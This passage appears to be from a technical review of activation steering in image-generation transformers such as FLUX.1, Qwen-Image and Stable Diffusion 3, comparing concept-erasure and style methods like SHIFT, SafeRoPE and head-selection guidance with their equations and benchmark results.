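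The replacement test is less local in FLUX than in PixArt-α. In a cross-attention transformer, replacing the text in one layer changes the prompt only for that layer. In FLUX, the replaced text state continues into later blocks unless the software restores the original. The procedure, as described, also replaces only the text-stream input, so the pooled embedding of the original prompt presumably stayed in place and could still carry information about the subject. The test shows which blocks depend on prompt information, but it does not show that adding a steering vector there would work.

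The words of the prompt may matter less later in the network. *DifFRACT* breaks text-stream activations into learned features and finds that most features at layer 18 no longer represent the content of words. They respond mainly to control tokens, especially the end-of-prompt token. A few features still represent content, such as one for food. The proposed explanation is that earlier attention operations have moved most of the content to the image stream.

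Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in Qwen-Image by blocking parts of the attention. Qwen-Image's text encoder wraps the prompt in a chat template, which leaves five formatting tokens after the prompt. These tokens contain little about the prompt at first. Replacing them with their average over 100 other prompts usually left the image almost unchanged (median similarity 0.99). Inside the transformer, however, 19% of the image tokens' attention on GenEval went to these five tokens, compared with 4.6% to all the words of the prompt.

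When Li and colleagues stopped the formatting tokens from attending to the prompt, the model still drew an apple. The apple disappeared within the first two blocks when they stopped these tokens from attending to the image instead. They conclude that the first block transfers the object from the prompt to the image, that the second transfers it from the image to the formatting tokens, and that image tokens later use the formatting tokens as a source.

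The evidence for this account comes from a single denoising step of a distilled model and a few examples with simple objects. FLUX.1's text encoders, T5 and CLIP, use no chat template, though the end-of-prompt token in *DifFRACT* may have a similar role. If the account is right, a vector added only at the word "apple" would not change other text tokens that have since taken on the same content. The constant vectors of Meral and colleagues avoid this problem because they change every text token.

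### The image stream

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, the few channels (entries of the activation vector) with far larger values than the rest. They compared the two streams in FLUX.1 [dev], FLUX.1 [schnell], FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image, and also tested SANA1.5, which has a single stream. At each layer, they ranked channels by the absolute value of their mean over all tokens.

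Zeroing the top channels at every layer and step made images match their prompts much less well. The drop in prompt match was similar for the text and image streams, but zeroing channels in the image stream damaged image quality more. Zeroing the same number of lowest-ranked channels had little effect. But these channels already have small values, so zeroing them changes the activations much less. The comparison therefore does not separate a channel's importance from the size of the change.

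A second experiment is more informative about where content can be changed. Turri and colleagues generated two images from the same starting noise with different prompts, and copied the top channels from the source run into the target run at every step. They tried different depths and numbers of channels on 3,515 prompt pairs. They got the best mixtures of the two images by copying channels from the middle layers of the image stream and none from the text stream.

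The best setting copied 1,024 channels in every model except SANA1.5. That is a third of FLUX.1's 3,072 channels, so the title's "few channels" does not describe this experiment well. In the main tests, Turri and colleagues copied channels only within the area of the source image's main subject, which they located by clustering the image tokens on just 12 channels.

Without this restriction, the image generated by FLUX.1 [schnell] had a similarity of 96.3 to the source image and 3.1 to the target image, compared with 42.4 and 47.5 with the restriction. Copying a third of the channels at every position in the middle layers thus reproduced the source image almost completely, even though the text stream still held the target's prompt.

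This is a transplant between two particular images, like the copied attention maps of Prompt-to-Prompt, rather than activation steering. It shows that the image stream has enough influence at these depths, but not that a single averaged vector for a concept would have the same effect.

The result need not contradict Meral and colleagues, whose vectors lost most of their effect when image tokens could no longer use the steered text. Those vectors changed how the model uses its prompt, for instance to write the requested words legibly, whereas the transplant replaced content already in the picture.

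A test with photographs of particular subjects supports the same conclusion. Turri and colleagues compared their image-stream transplant with TokenVerse, which carries a subject into a new image through the text stream. On FLUX.1 [dev], the transplant scored higher on similarity to the subject (77.2 against 67.0) but lower on following the new prompt (75.3 against 82.5).

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also steers the image stream of FLUX.1. It fits its curve to the updates that block 18, the last double-stream block, makes to image tokens, and applies the resulting change from that block onwards. The researchers chose this block because its activations were large and because replacing them had the most effect on the attributes they studied. They excluded image patches whose activations were in the largest 1%, since these carried no information about the concept. Averaging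 over all image tokens could include such patches and give a poorer steering vector.

### Single attention heads

In some heads, $m$ is near one, so the output consists almost entirely of its text part. For the prompt "An apple", Li and colleagues found a head in Qwen-Image in which 99.8% of the image tokens' attention went to the formatting tokens. Steering such a head would resemble steering a cross-attention head, except that the text tokens may contain information from the image.

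High attention to the prompt is a poor criterion for choosing heads. In one experiment, Li and colleagues ran Qwen-Image on "An apple" and "A banana", then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one head after another. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words did not produce a banana, but starting with those that attended least produced one after about 18% of the 1,440 heads had been copied.

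Of those heads, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten, and only 96 in the middle forty. The early heads alone changed the fruit cleanly. The late heads left some distortion, and the middle heads changed almost nothing.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the formatting tokens hold the object's identity. But the copied keys and values include those of the image tokens, which may already encode the banana, so the experiment cannot show which tokens the identity came from. Still, the result shows that heads with little direct attention to the prompt can control what the picture contains.

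Li and colleagues also switched off 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured how often the requested objects were correct.

| Heads switched off in Qwen-Image | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 76.1 |
| 288 that attend most to the prompt's words | 75.5 |
| 288 that attend most to the formatting tokens | 69.6 |
| 288 at random | 51.3 |

So the heads that attend most to the prompt's words matter little after the early steps. Removing heads at random probably did so much damage because some of them connect different parts of the image. Removing even a small fraction of such heads broke the picture into unrelated patches.

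The finding is a reason not to choose steering sites by attention weights alone. It does not directly contradict the method of Zarei and colleagues, which also uses the size of the text values and selects whole blocks.

### SafeRoPE: rotating queries and keys in selected heads

SafeRoPE, the method of Yang and colleagues, suppresses unwanted concepts in FLUX.1 by changing attention in some heads. It builds on rotary positional embedding (RoPE), which tells the model where tokens are by rotating each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. With $R_m$ and $R_n$ for the rotations at positions $m$ and $n$,

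$$(R_mq)^\top(R_nk)=q^\top R_{n-m}k ,$$

so the attention score depends only on the relative position. FLUX.1 gives all text tokens position zero. When Yang and colleagues assigned them random positions instead, most ordinary prompts still gave the expected images, but prompts for nudity, violence and some artistic styles often failed. Random rotations can also spoil harmless but complex prompts, so they set out to learn more selective ones.

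They begin by running FLUX.1 on unsafe prompts and collecting, for each head, the queries and keys of the words that name the unsafe subject. A singular value decomposition then finds the $r$ main directions of these vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. The risk score of a query (and likewise of a key) is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

$$\rho(q)=\frac{\|U^\top q\|^2}{\|q\|^2}.$$

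A head qualifies for steering if scores above 0.7 are much more common on unsafe prompts than on safe ones, by at least 50 percentage points. In each selected head, the method changes the query to

$$\tilde q=\Big[U\exp\!\big(\rho(q)\,A\big)U^\top+(I-UU^\top)\Big]q ,$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix with $A^\top=-A$, which makes the exponential a rotation. For $r=2$, it rotates a plane by an angle proportional to the risk score. A vector with a score of zero stays the same, and every vector keeps its length, whereas projection would shorten it.

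Training increases the change in the predicted velocity on unsafe prompts and keeps it small on ordinary captions from MS-COCO. It does not specify what the model should draw instead for unsafe prompts.

SafeRoPE counts as activation steering because it changes activations by a rule learned beforehand, but it uses a subspace and a map where CASteer uses one vector. The rotation changes the attention weights but not the values, so it can make image tokens draw less on an unsafe word but cannot supply a replacement. The rotations must differ between tokens, since rotating a query and a key in the same way leaves their score unchanged.

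| Share of images with nudity | I2P, 854 explicit prompts | Unsafe-1K |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], unmodified | 10.3% | 38.8% |
| random rotations | 8.9% | 35.2% |
| EraseAnything (fine-tuning) | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| SafeRoPE | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], unmodified | 6.9% | 41.9% |
| SafeRoPE on schnell | 4.2% | 14.6% |

On I2P, SafeRoPE and EraseAnything differ by about four images on dev. SafeRoPE's advantage on Unsafe-1K is larger, but Yang and colleagues created that set and took their training prompts from it. The main text describes no held-out portion, so I2P is the better test of how SafeRoPE handles new prompts.

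For bloody images, judged with CLIP, the unsafe rate on dev fell from 68.1% to 15.5%, compared with 25.2% for the best other method. In the nudity test, the side effects on ordinary captions were small. The CLIP score stayed at 31.3, and FID improved from 76.8 to 68.9.

The result depends heavily on a few settings. With $r=2$ the method removed little nudity, leaving rates of 10.4% on I2P and 34.0% on Unsafe-1K. With $r=10$ the I2P rate was 11.1%, slightly above the unmodified model's. Image tokens normally get much weaker starting values than text tokens. When both used the same rotation matrix instead, the rates were 9.3% on I2P and 24.2% on Unsafe-1K. Rotating all heads instead of only the selected ones damaged the images.

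### Choosing heads without a concept vector

The search among heads by Ahn and colleagues shows that interventions on single heads can change an image's style without a direction for that style. Their method builds on perturbed-attention guidance (PAG), which weakens the model by replacing a head's attention weights $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, so that each token attends only to itself. The sampler then moves away from the weakened prediction:

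$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{original}}-w\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{perturbed}} .$$

Whatever the head normally contributes becomes stronger in the final image. The activations change only in the weakened pass, and the effect comes from the difference between two final predictions, as in classifier-free guidance. The method is therefore a borderline case of activation steering. Ahn and colleagues also developed SoftPAG, a milder version that uses $(1-u)A+uI$. On most measures, the best results came with $u$ below one.

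In Stable Diffusion 3, the effect of guidance depended on which attention head it used. One head made images darker, another gave them a blue tone, and a third slanted the shapes. Using two heads at once combined their effects. Heads in the same layer often differed so much that a layer with poor results overall could contain several useful heads.

The search procedure, HeadHunter, tests each head by generating images for a set of prompts and seeds and scoring them, then keeps the heads with the best average scores. It can repeat the search with the selected heads already in place, which helps find heads that give blurry images alone but add a strong colour or style when combined with others.

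To improve general image quality, Ahn and colleagues ran one round with 20 pairs of prompts and seeds and kept 24 heads. The best six alone matched or improved on the FID of the best whole layer.

For styles, they ran five rounds and kept three heads in each. They then tested the selected heads on 50 new subjects, with these results (higher is better for all three scores):

| Stable Diffusion 3 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
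|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 19.66 | 5.37 | −0.591 |
| classifier-free guidance, scale 3 | 20.87 | 5.71 | 0.844 |
| selected heads, scale 3 | 20.70 | 5.92 | 0.470 |
| both | 20.92 | 5.93 | 0.845 |

Head guidance is clearly better than no guidance. Adding it to classifier-free guidance raises the aesthetic score but hardly changes the other two scores. These scores measure general preference or how well the image matches the prompt, so the evidence for a stronger style comes mainly from the example images.

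The selected heads were spread across the network, with each layer containing less than 12% of them. Only 2.9% of the heads selected for general quality were in layer 16 or deeper, compared with 24.8% of those selected for style. Steering a single layer could therefore miss much of what controls a style in Stable Diffusion 3, although the search did not test whether adding vectors in these heads would work.

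Ahn and colleagues included the style in the prompt when they searched for heads. With an empty prompt, the heads selected for art nouveau or line drawing still produced some of the style, but those selected for a psychedelic style had only a weak effect. Some heads therefore influence style by themselves, while others mostly amplify a style the prompt already requests.

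## Steering the text stream of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5

SHIFT, the method of Konovalova and colleagues, erases a named concept from joint-attention transformers. In FLUX.1, it subtracts a vector from the text stream after each of the 19 double-stream blocks and another vector from the pooled text embedding, so it covers both paths from the prompt to the image. The method suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can leave the steering out.

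In the April 2026 version of their paper, Konovalova and colleagues steered the text tokens' part of the joint-attention output. In the November 2026 version, they steered each block's output instead and kept the earlier variant for comparison. The results below are for block outputs unless labeled as the attention variant.

### How SHIFT finds its vectors

SHIFT starts from contrastive prompt pairs. For nudity, Konovalova and colleagues combine 15 descriptions of people, such as "an old man" or "two women", with nine contexts, such as "on a beach" or "smiling". They pair each of the 135 resulting prompts with a version that adds nudity. For a painter's style, they pair an ImageNet class name with the same name plus the style.

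Let $h_{\ell,j}$ be the state of text token $j$ after block $\ell$. With $n$ prompt pairs, the averaged difference is

$$\Delta_{\ell,j} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[h^{+}_{\ell,j}(k)-h^{-}_{\ell,j}(k)\big],$$

where $+$ marks the run that names the concept. Normalising this difference gives the steering vector $v_{\ell,j}$. SHIFT uses the vectors from the first denoising step at all later steps.

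Each position in the text sequence has its own steering vector. In the first version of the paper, which steered attention outputs, these token-wise vectors lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.3 to 15.9, while one vector averaged over all positions lowered it only to 22.8 at the same nominal strength. A vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier did slightly worse, at 23.9. Token-wise vectors also altered pictures of Mickey Mouse more, with an FID of 112 against 100 and 97 for the other two, so part of their advantage may come from a larger overall change.

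Most of FLUX.1's text positions lie beyond the end of an ordinary prompt and hold the same padding tokens every time. This may explain why a vector tied to a specific position, such as the fifth or fiftieth, can suit prompts with different wording.

### How strongly it steers

SHIFT computes the strength separately for each prompt, as a product of three factors:

$$\alpha = \gamma\, c\, \eta, \qquad c = \min\!\big(\max(\cos(e_{\text{prompt}}, e_{\text{concept}}),\,0),\,\delta\big).$$

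The number $\gamma$ is the nominal strength. The factor $c$ is the gate, the cosine between the embeddings of the user's prompt and of the concept's name, limited to values between zero and $\delta$. The factor $\eta$ comes from a linear classifier trained to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. The method then changes each text state and restores its original length:

$$\tilde h_{\ell,j} = h_{\ell,j}-\alpha\, v_{\ell,j}, \qquad h'_{\ell,j} = \frac{\|h_{\ell,j}\|}{\|\tilde h_{\ell,j}\|}\;\tilde h_{\ell,j}.$$

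The rescaling appears in the paper's pseudocode but not in its equations.

Konovalova and colleagues describe the gate on FLUX.1 [schnell] for $\gamma=225$ and $\delta=0.15$. With these settings, a prompt with a cosine of 0.05 gets a strength of 11.25 before the classifier acts, and no prompt gets more than 33.75. The gate is fully open for all of their Snoopy prompts, whose strength after the classifier is 27.95. For prompts about five other subjects, the median strength is 1.04, and the gate is fully open for only 1.5% of them.

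Without the upper limit, the strength would keep growing for prompts that closely match the concept. In the example images for nudity, removing the limit could make the person disappear along with the nudity.

Ordinary captions get little steering. Across the seven I2P categories, the gate is completely closed on 44% to 77% of MS-COCO captions. About half would close it by chance, since unrelated texts have cosines centred near zero. I2P prompts are much more likely to open the gate fully, doing so 29 to 86 times as often as MS-COCO captions in the categories where at least one caption does.

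The gate reduces the damage for a given amount of erasure. On schnell, SHIFT with the gate left 105 NudeNet detections and raised FID on 5,000 ordinary captions by 0.28, while an ungated run at strength 25 left 112 detections and raised FID by 0.53. Konovalova and colleagues compare the gated run with an ungated one at strength 30, which removed more nudity, but the run at strength 25 is closer to the gated run in how much it erased.

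The pooled text embedding has its own vector, strength and cosine gate. The printed equation puts an upper limit on this gate too, but the pseudocode does not, so a reimplementation has to choose between them. In FLUX.1, steering this embedding also affects the single-stream blocks, where SHIFT does not steer the text tokens.

In an ablation with the attention variant on schnell, steering the pooled embedding alone lowered Snoopy's CLIP score only from 28.29 to 26.35. Adding the transformer vectors lowered it to 20.05 at a strength of 100 and 15.99 at 500. Konovalova and colleagues conclude that neither intervention is enough alone, but the ablation supports this only for the pooled embedding, because the table contains no run that steered only the transformer.

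In the same ablation, removing the classifier at a strength of 500 lowered Snoopy's score further, to 13.26, but it also lowered Mickey Mouse's from 26.63 to 24.95 and that of "legislator", an unrelated subject, from 22.90 to 20.11. For nudity on FLUX.1 [dev], with vectors from schnell and a strength of 250, adding the classifier reduced detections from 251 to 152 and improved FID on 1,000 captions from 74.7 to 71.5. If the classifier only weakened the steering, it would be unlikely to remove more nudity, so it seems to direct the change to the activations where it is needed.

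### Nudity

The clearest test is nudity on I2P. The table gives the number of NudeNet detections.

| Model | Unmodified | SHIFT | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 612 | 105 | 342 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 605 | 152 | 173 (UCE) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 267 | 29 | not tested |

On schnell, the best fine-tuned baseline leaves more than three times as many detections as SHIFT. Distilled models are awkward to fine-tune because ordinary training can undo their ability to generate images in four steps. Steering avoids this problem.

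The margin on dev is much smaller. UCE leaves 21 more detections than SHIFT, and EraseAnything leaves 199. Konovalova and colleagues took these counts from the EraseAnything paper rather than rerunning the methods, so differences in sampling or detector settings could explain a gap this small.

It is also unclear which variant produced the count of 152 detections. A more detailed table lists that count under the attention variant with vectors from schnell. The gated block-output method has 156 detections at a strength of 250 and 126 at 280. At both strengths, its FID on ordinary captions is 35.0, slightly below the unmodified model's 35.8, and its CLIP score is about 0.2 lower. Without the gate, detections fell to 79, but the CLIP score dropped from 30.91 to 29.70.

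Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the largest relative reduction, 89%. Detections of female body parts fell from 81 to 6, so the change was not limited to harmless cases such as bare feet. FID went from 28.29 to 27.60 and the CLIP score from 31.76 to 31.74. These results are good evidence that the method is not specific to FLUX.1, although there is no competing method to compare it with.

SHIFT compares the prompt with the word for a concept, so Konovalova and colleagues checked whether it is little more than a keyword filter. They searched I2P for 133 patterns, including slang, anatomical terms and misspellings, and found only 72 prompts that named nudity in any form. On dev, SHIFT reduced detections by 90% for these prompts (from 61 to 6) and by 73% for the other 4,631 (from 544 to 146), so the reduction is substantial even when the prompt does not name the concept. The starting numbers, 61 and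 544, are estimates, because the researchers divided the published total of 605 in proportion to the counts from their own unsteered run.

### Characters and styles

Konovalova and colleagues use 80 prompt templates to compare Snoopy, the target, with five subjects that should stay recognisable. The schnell figures are means over nine seeds at a strength of 250. The dev figures come from the gated method with vectors taken from schnell.

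| CLIP score | schnell | schnell, steered | dev | dev, steered | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (erased) | 28.01 | 14.38 | 27.43 | 13.78 | 29.19 | 18.80 |
| Mickey Mouse | 26.72 | 25.46 | 26.20 | 26.35 | 26.76 | 26.66 |
| SpongeBob | 27.94 | 27.34 | 27.14 | 26.78 | 28.78 | 28.79 |
| Pikachu | 27.17 | 27.00 | 26.90 | 26.65 | 27.56 | 27.59 |
| dog | 24.70 | 24.36 | 24.19 | 23.60 | 24.62 | 24.57 |
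| legislator | 21.89 | 21.28 | 20.51 | 20.71 | 22.50 | 22.51 |

The drop for Snoopy is far larger than the variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 after steering. On schnell, the scores for the other five subjects all fall by at most 1.3 points. ESD barely affected Snoopy on dev, leaving its score at 26.77.

The vectors also worked when the prompt did not name Snoopy. For "Charlie Brown's dog", the match with "Snoopy" fell from 24.55 to 17.01, and for "Schulz's beagle character" from 22.40 to 14.15. These prompts were not optimised against SHIFT, and Konovalova and colleagues did not test attackers who search for prompts that keep the gate closed.

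Styles need a stricter gate because each painter's name is close to many others in the embedding space. SHIFT therefore applies no steering below a cosine similarity of 0.2 and caps the gate at 0.5. GPT-4o judged whether each image was in a given artist's style.

| Images judged to be in the style | Unmodified | SHIFT | Competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| schnell: Van Gogh, erased | 80% | 20% | 23% (UCE) |
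| schnell: four other old artists | 85% | 81% | 75% (UCE) |
| schnell: McKernan, erased | 88% | 30% | 62% (UCE) |
| schnell: other modern artists | 86% | 75% | 64% (UCE) |
| dev: Van Gogh, erased | 68% | 10% | 20% (ESD) |
| dev: four other old artists | 80% | 76% | 64% (ESD) |
| dev: McKernan, erased | 88% | 32% | 68% (ESD) |
| dev: other modern artists | 81% | 68% | 67% (ESD) |

SHIFT removed each target style at least as well as the competing method and preserved the other styles better. The advantage is small for Van Gogh on schnell, where the sample contains only 20 prompts per artist. Modern artists are harder for both methods. Steering away from McKernan reduced recognition of other modern artists' styles by 11 to 13 percentage points.

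### Seven categories at once

To remove all seven I2P categories together, SHIFT adds their steering vectors, each with its own gate. The share of inappropriate images fell from 40.6% to 14.0% on schnell and from 38.4% to 15.4% on dev, where EraseAnything reached 29.2%. Sexual content remained the hardest category on dev, with 23.7% of images inappropriate, compared with 9.1% for violence.

For these rates, Konovalova and colleagues count an image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or NudeNet detects any body part on its list, including feet and bellies. In a separate analysis using Q16 alone, SHIFT at a strength of 250 reduced the rate from 23.5% to 5.8% on prompts in a single category and from 27.4% to 4.2% on the 379 prompts in two or more. SHIFT therefore lowers the rate with or without NudeNet's broad definition, but that definition affects the starting rate.

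The success of the combined vector says less about separate concepts than the number seven suggests. Among six of the categories, the average cosine between two steering vectors was 0.89, and no pair was below 0.81. Vectors for these categories had negative cosines with those for concrete objects. If all six strengths are equal, adding six vectors of length one with an average cosine of 0.89 gives a vector of length

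$$\sqrt{6+30\times0.89}\approx 5.7,$$

compared with 2.4 if they were perpendicular. The combination mostly pushes harder along one shared "inappropriate" direction. It is not a test of removing seven unrelated things, such as a character, a style and an object, in one image.

Steering with the shared direction makes images match ordinary captions less well. With all seven categories removed on dev, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.91 to 28.58, while FID improved from 35.83 to 33.76. FID can improve even when images follow their prompts less well, because it is calculated without regard to which caption belongs to which picture.

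### Why the text stream can carry the change

SHIFT changes no image token directly, so it can affect the image only through joint attention. Meral and colleagues give independent evidence that changes to the text stream can strongly affect the image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They fitted vectors only to the text stream, in the pass with the prompt, during the first half of the denoising steps. The vectors, 35,328 numbers in total, recovered 89.5% of the reward gain on legible text and 73.7% of the gain on human preference.

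However, vectors fitted only to the image stream did about as well, recovering 91.4% and 84.9% when they acted in both passes and at all steps. So the text stream is an effective place to steer, but probably not the only one. It also has a disadvantage for erasure, because the image tokens in the first block attend to the text before SHIFT changes it and may already contain some of the concept.

SHIFT stops steering at the end of the double-stream blocks. *FluxSpace* (2024), an earlier editing method for FLUX.1, also works only in these blocks. The paper bases this choice on the fact that these blocks have separate spaces for text and image features, while the single-stream blocks do not. The steered text tokens still enter the single-stream blocks, where image tokens can still attend to them.

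### The argument for block outputs

Konovalova and colleagues justify their choice of site with a short calculation. Take a single prompt pair. Let $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the text states that enter a block with and without the concept, and let $R_+$ and $R_-$ be the updates that the block adds. The outputs differ by

$$(X_+ + R_+)-(X_- + R_-) = (X_+-X_-)+(R_+-R_-).$$

Subtracting this whole difference from the output $X_+ + R_+$ gives $X_- + R_-$, exactly the text state from the run without the concept. Subtracting only the difference of the updates gives

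$$X_+ + R_- = (X_- + R_-)+(X_+-X_-),$$

which still contains everything about the concept that had accumulated before this block. A method that measures only the update therefore misses part of what it should remove.

The algebra is correct, but it bears more on which difference to measure than on where to subtract it. Subtracting a vector $v$ from the update $R$ has the same effect as subtracting it from the output $X+R$, since $X+(R-v)=(X+R)-v$. One could therefore measure the full difference between outputs and subtract it from the update instead of the output, with the same result.

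The method as used also loses this exactness. Averaging over 135 pairs gives a vector that generally doesn't equal the difference for any single pair. Normalising the vector discards its length, and $\alpha$ sets a chosen length instead. Even with the exact difference, steering one block after another removes the concept more than once.

Suppose, for example, that the text states of a prompt pair differ by 2 along the concept's direction when they enter the first block. Without steering, each block adds 1 to this difference, so it is 3 after the first block and 4 after the second. Subtracting 3 after the first block brings the difference to zero. If the second block then adds nothing, subtracting 4 after it leaves −4. Subtracting only what each block adds, which is 1, leaves the original 2 in place. Neither rule matches a run without the concept at both blocks.

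Vectors from earlier blocks persist into later ones. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that in language models, skip connections carry a vector added to the residual stream through to the output. SHIFT's rescaling keeps the states from growing longer, but repeated subtraction can still turn them further and further away from the concept, so the gate and the choice of $\gamma$ have to prevent that.

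Other researchers avoid counting the same change twice by measuring the blocks in order. When Meral and colleagues average differences between two models, they measure each block with the vectors for all earlier blocks already in place. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, do the same with a more flexible rule of change. They fit the change for the first layer, run the model with it, and then fit the second. In their tests, this controlled the output more effectively than fitting all layers at once. SHIFT takes its vectors from unsteered runs, so measuring in order would be a natural improvement to test. It would not solve everything, since the averaged vectors of Meral and colleagues did much worse than the trained ones even when measured in order.

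Research on language models separately supports steering block outputs. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares steering after the whole block with steering inside it, before or after the feed-forward network. In one Llama model, the feed-forward network's output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the full block output, and a change confined to it misses what attention and the skip connection contribute. Learned changes at the block output came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average and required training only 0.04% of the parameters.

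This supports the view that block outputs allow a wide range of changes. But Adila and colleagues train a function that computes each change from the current activation, while SHIFT subtracts stored vectors. The trained function's results therefore do not show that an averaged difference is a good choice at this site.

### Block outputs against attention outputs

Konovalova and colleagues also compared the two sites experimentally on schnell, using nudity as the concept and no cosine gate on the transformer vectors. They measured FID on 5,000 ordinary captions. The strengths are on different scales at the two sites, so only the results are comparable.

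| Text tokens steered at | Strength | NudeNet detections | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| no site | – | 612 | 31.6 |
| block outputs | 25 | 112 | 32.2 |
| block outputs | 30 | 85 | 32.3 |
| block outputs | 35 | 52 | 32.5 |
| attention outputs | 250 | 122 | 33.9 |
| attention outputs | 500 | 97 | 34.5 |

Steering works on both attention outputs and block outputs. Steering attention outputs removed 84% of the detections at the higher strength, so the text rows of joint attention are a usable place to erase a concept. However, it raised FID more than steering block outputs did. FID rose by 2.9 with 97 detections remaining, compared with 0.7 with 85 remaining for block outputs. Even the strongest block-output setting, which left 52 detections, had a better FID than the weakest attention setting.

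For the attention setting with 122 detections, the paper also gives a second FID, 68.72, in a different ablation. The two values probably differ because of the number of images, since small sets raise FID. The first version of the paper gives 68.72 for a set of 1,000 captions, on which the unmodified model scored 66.81. Steering increased FID by 1.9 on that set and by 2.3 in the site comparison, so the two results agree reasonably well when each is compared with its own baseline.

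The pattern is similar for Snoopy on dev. Steering attention outputs lowered Snoopy's CLIP score to 11.98, but it also lowered the scores for Mickey Mouse from 26.20 to 22.70 and for "legislator" from 20.51 to 17.90. Steering block outputs without the gate left Snoopy at 16.42, Mickey Mouse at 26.44 and "legislator" at 19.87. Steering attention outputs erased Snoopy more strongly, so some of the extra damage may come from stronger steering. Strength is probably not the full explanation, because block-output steering with the gate and vectors from schnell lowered Snoopy to 13.78 and still left Mickey Mouse at 26.35.

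The reported FIDs are less helpful here because, for all five preserved subjects, they are identical to two decimals in the runs with and without the gate, although the CLIP scores differ. One row is probably a copy of the other.

The experiment tests something narrower than the algebra, which compares a block's output with its complete update from both attention and the feed-forward network. The attention variant changes only the attention part. *DifFRACT* describes how, in FLUX.1, this part passes through a modulation gate before it joins the text stream. The gate rescales each entry of a vector added before it, by an amount that depends on the noise level and the pooled text embedding. The same block's feed-forward network then processes the shifted state. Either effect could explain the worse FID without differences accumulated in earlier blocks.

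The attention variant is also not an exact counterpart of CASteer, because it steers text tokens and CASteer steers image tokens. CASteer's change affects the image immediately and can vary between image regions, whereas a change to the text tokens affects the image only when image tokens attend to them in the next block. The higher FID is therefore evidence against this way of steering joint attention, and applying CASteer's rule to the image tokens could do better or worse.

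### Which blocks matter

On schnell, Konovalova and colleagues also steered the text stream in only part of the network. They number the double-stream blocks from 0 to 18.

| Blocks steered | CLIP score, Snoopy | CLIP score, Mickey Mouse | FID, Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.0 | 26.7 | – |
| 0 to 6 | 21.7 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| 6 to 12 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 33.9 |
| 12 to 18 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 28.2 |
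| all | 18.7 | 26.5 | 51.7 |

Steering only the first seven blocks produces about two thirds of the total drop for Snoopy. It also causes most of the change in pictures of Mickey Mouse, so restricting SHIFT to early blocks does not erase a concept without side effects. Steering all blocks still works best for erasure.

Early vectors have an advantage partly because they stay in the text stream and influence every later attention operation. Position must matter in some other way too, since vectors in blocks 12 to 18 do very little even though all 38 single-stream blocks are still ahead of them. If the pooled embedding was also steered in these runs, the late vectors may have contributed almost nothing, because their drop of 1.8 points is about the same as the 1.9 points from steering the pooled embedding alone in the earlier ablation. The weak effect of late vectors fits the finding in *DifFRACT*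 that most text-stream features at layer 18 no longer represent the content of words.

The best range of blocks to steer depends on the task. In the first version of the paper, Konovalova and colleagues used the attention variant, with vectors from 20 prompt pairs, to add concepts and to replace one concept with another. Adding a hat, a smile or an apple gave better pictures when they steered only the first nine blocks. Turning a dog into a cat or a banana into an apple worked best when they steered only the first seven. They saw no need to restrict the blocks for styles such as cyberpunk or impressionism. These comparisons rest on example images, in which the background often changes along with the intended object.

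## Other ways of finding what to change: sparse features, transport maps and non-linear paths

CASteer and SHIFT both start from the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. Meral and colleagues recovered much more of the reward gain with trained vectors than with averaged ones at the same sites, so when an averaged vector fails, the problem may be the direction rather than the layer. Some alternatives learn a dictionary of features before choosing any concept. Others fit a function that turns one set of activations into another, train a small controller, or trace a curve through several degrees of an attribute. Few researchers have tested the same method on both U-Nets and transformers.

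### Learning a dictionary of features

A network can represent more concepts than its activations have entries if the concepts correspond to overlapping directions and only a few occur at once. A single entry then responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor target for steering. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions from a large collection of activations.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied this technique to SDXL Turbo, the distilled version of SDXL. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $s$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

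$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)+b')\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{\rho} s_\rho f_\rho .$$

The vectors $f_\rho$ are the features, each of length one. Training looks for features that rebuild the activations accurately from few coefficients:

$$\min \sum_i \|\hat h_i - h_i\|^2 + \lambda \|s_i\|_0 ,$$

where $\|s_i\|_0$ is the number of coefficients that are not zero. Gradient descent cannot reduce such a count directly, so Surkov and colleagues enforce the limit with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped responding to anything.

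SDXL's U-Net has 11 blocks that contain cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched them off one at a time and kept the four with the largest effect on the image: one in the shrinking half, one in the bottleneck and two in the expanding half. They trained a separate autoencoder on each block's update, which combines the contributions of self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers. Each training set contained 384 million vectors from 1.5 million captions. Each vector has 1,280 entries, and each autoencoder has a dictionary of 5,120 features.

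With ten active features per vector, the reconstructions explained 74% of the variance in the shrinking half but only 59% in the bottleneck. Replacing an update with its reconstruction would therefore lose information. To steer, Surkov and colleagues keep the original update $\Delta_{ij}$ at grid position $(i,j)$ and add the feature to it:

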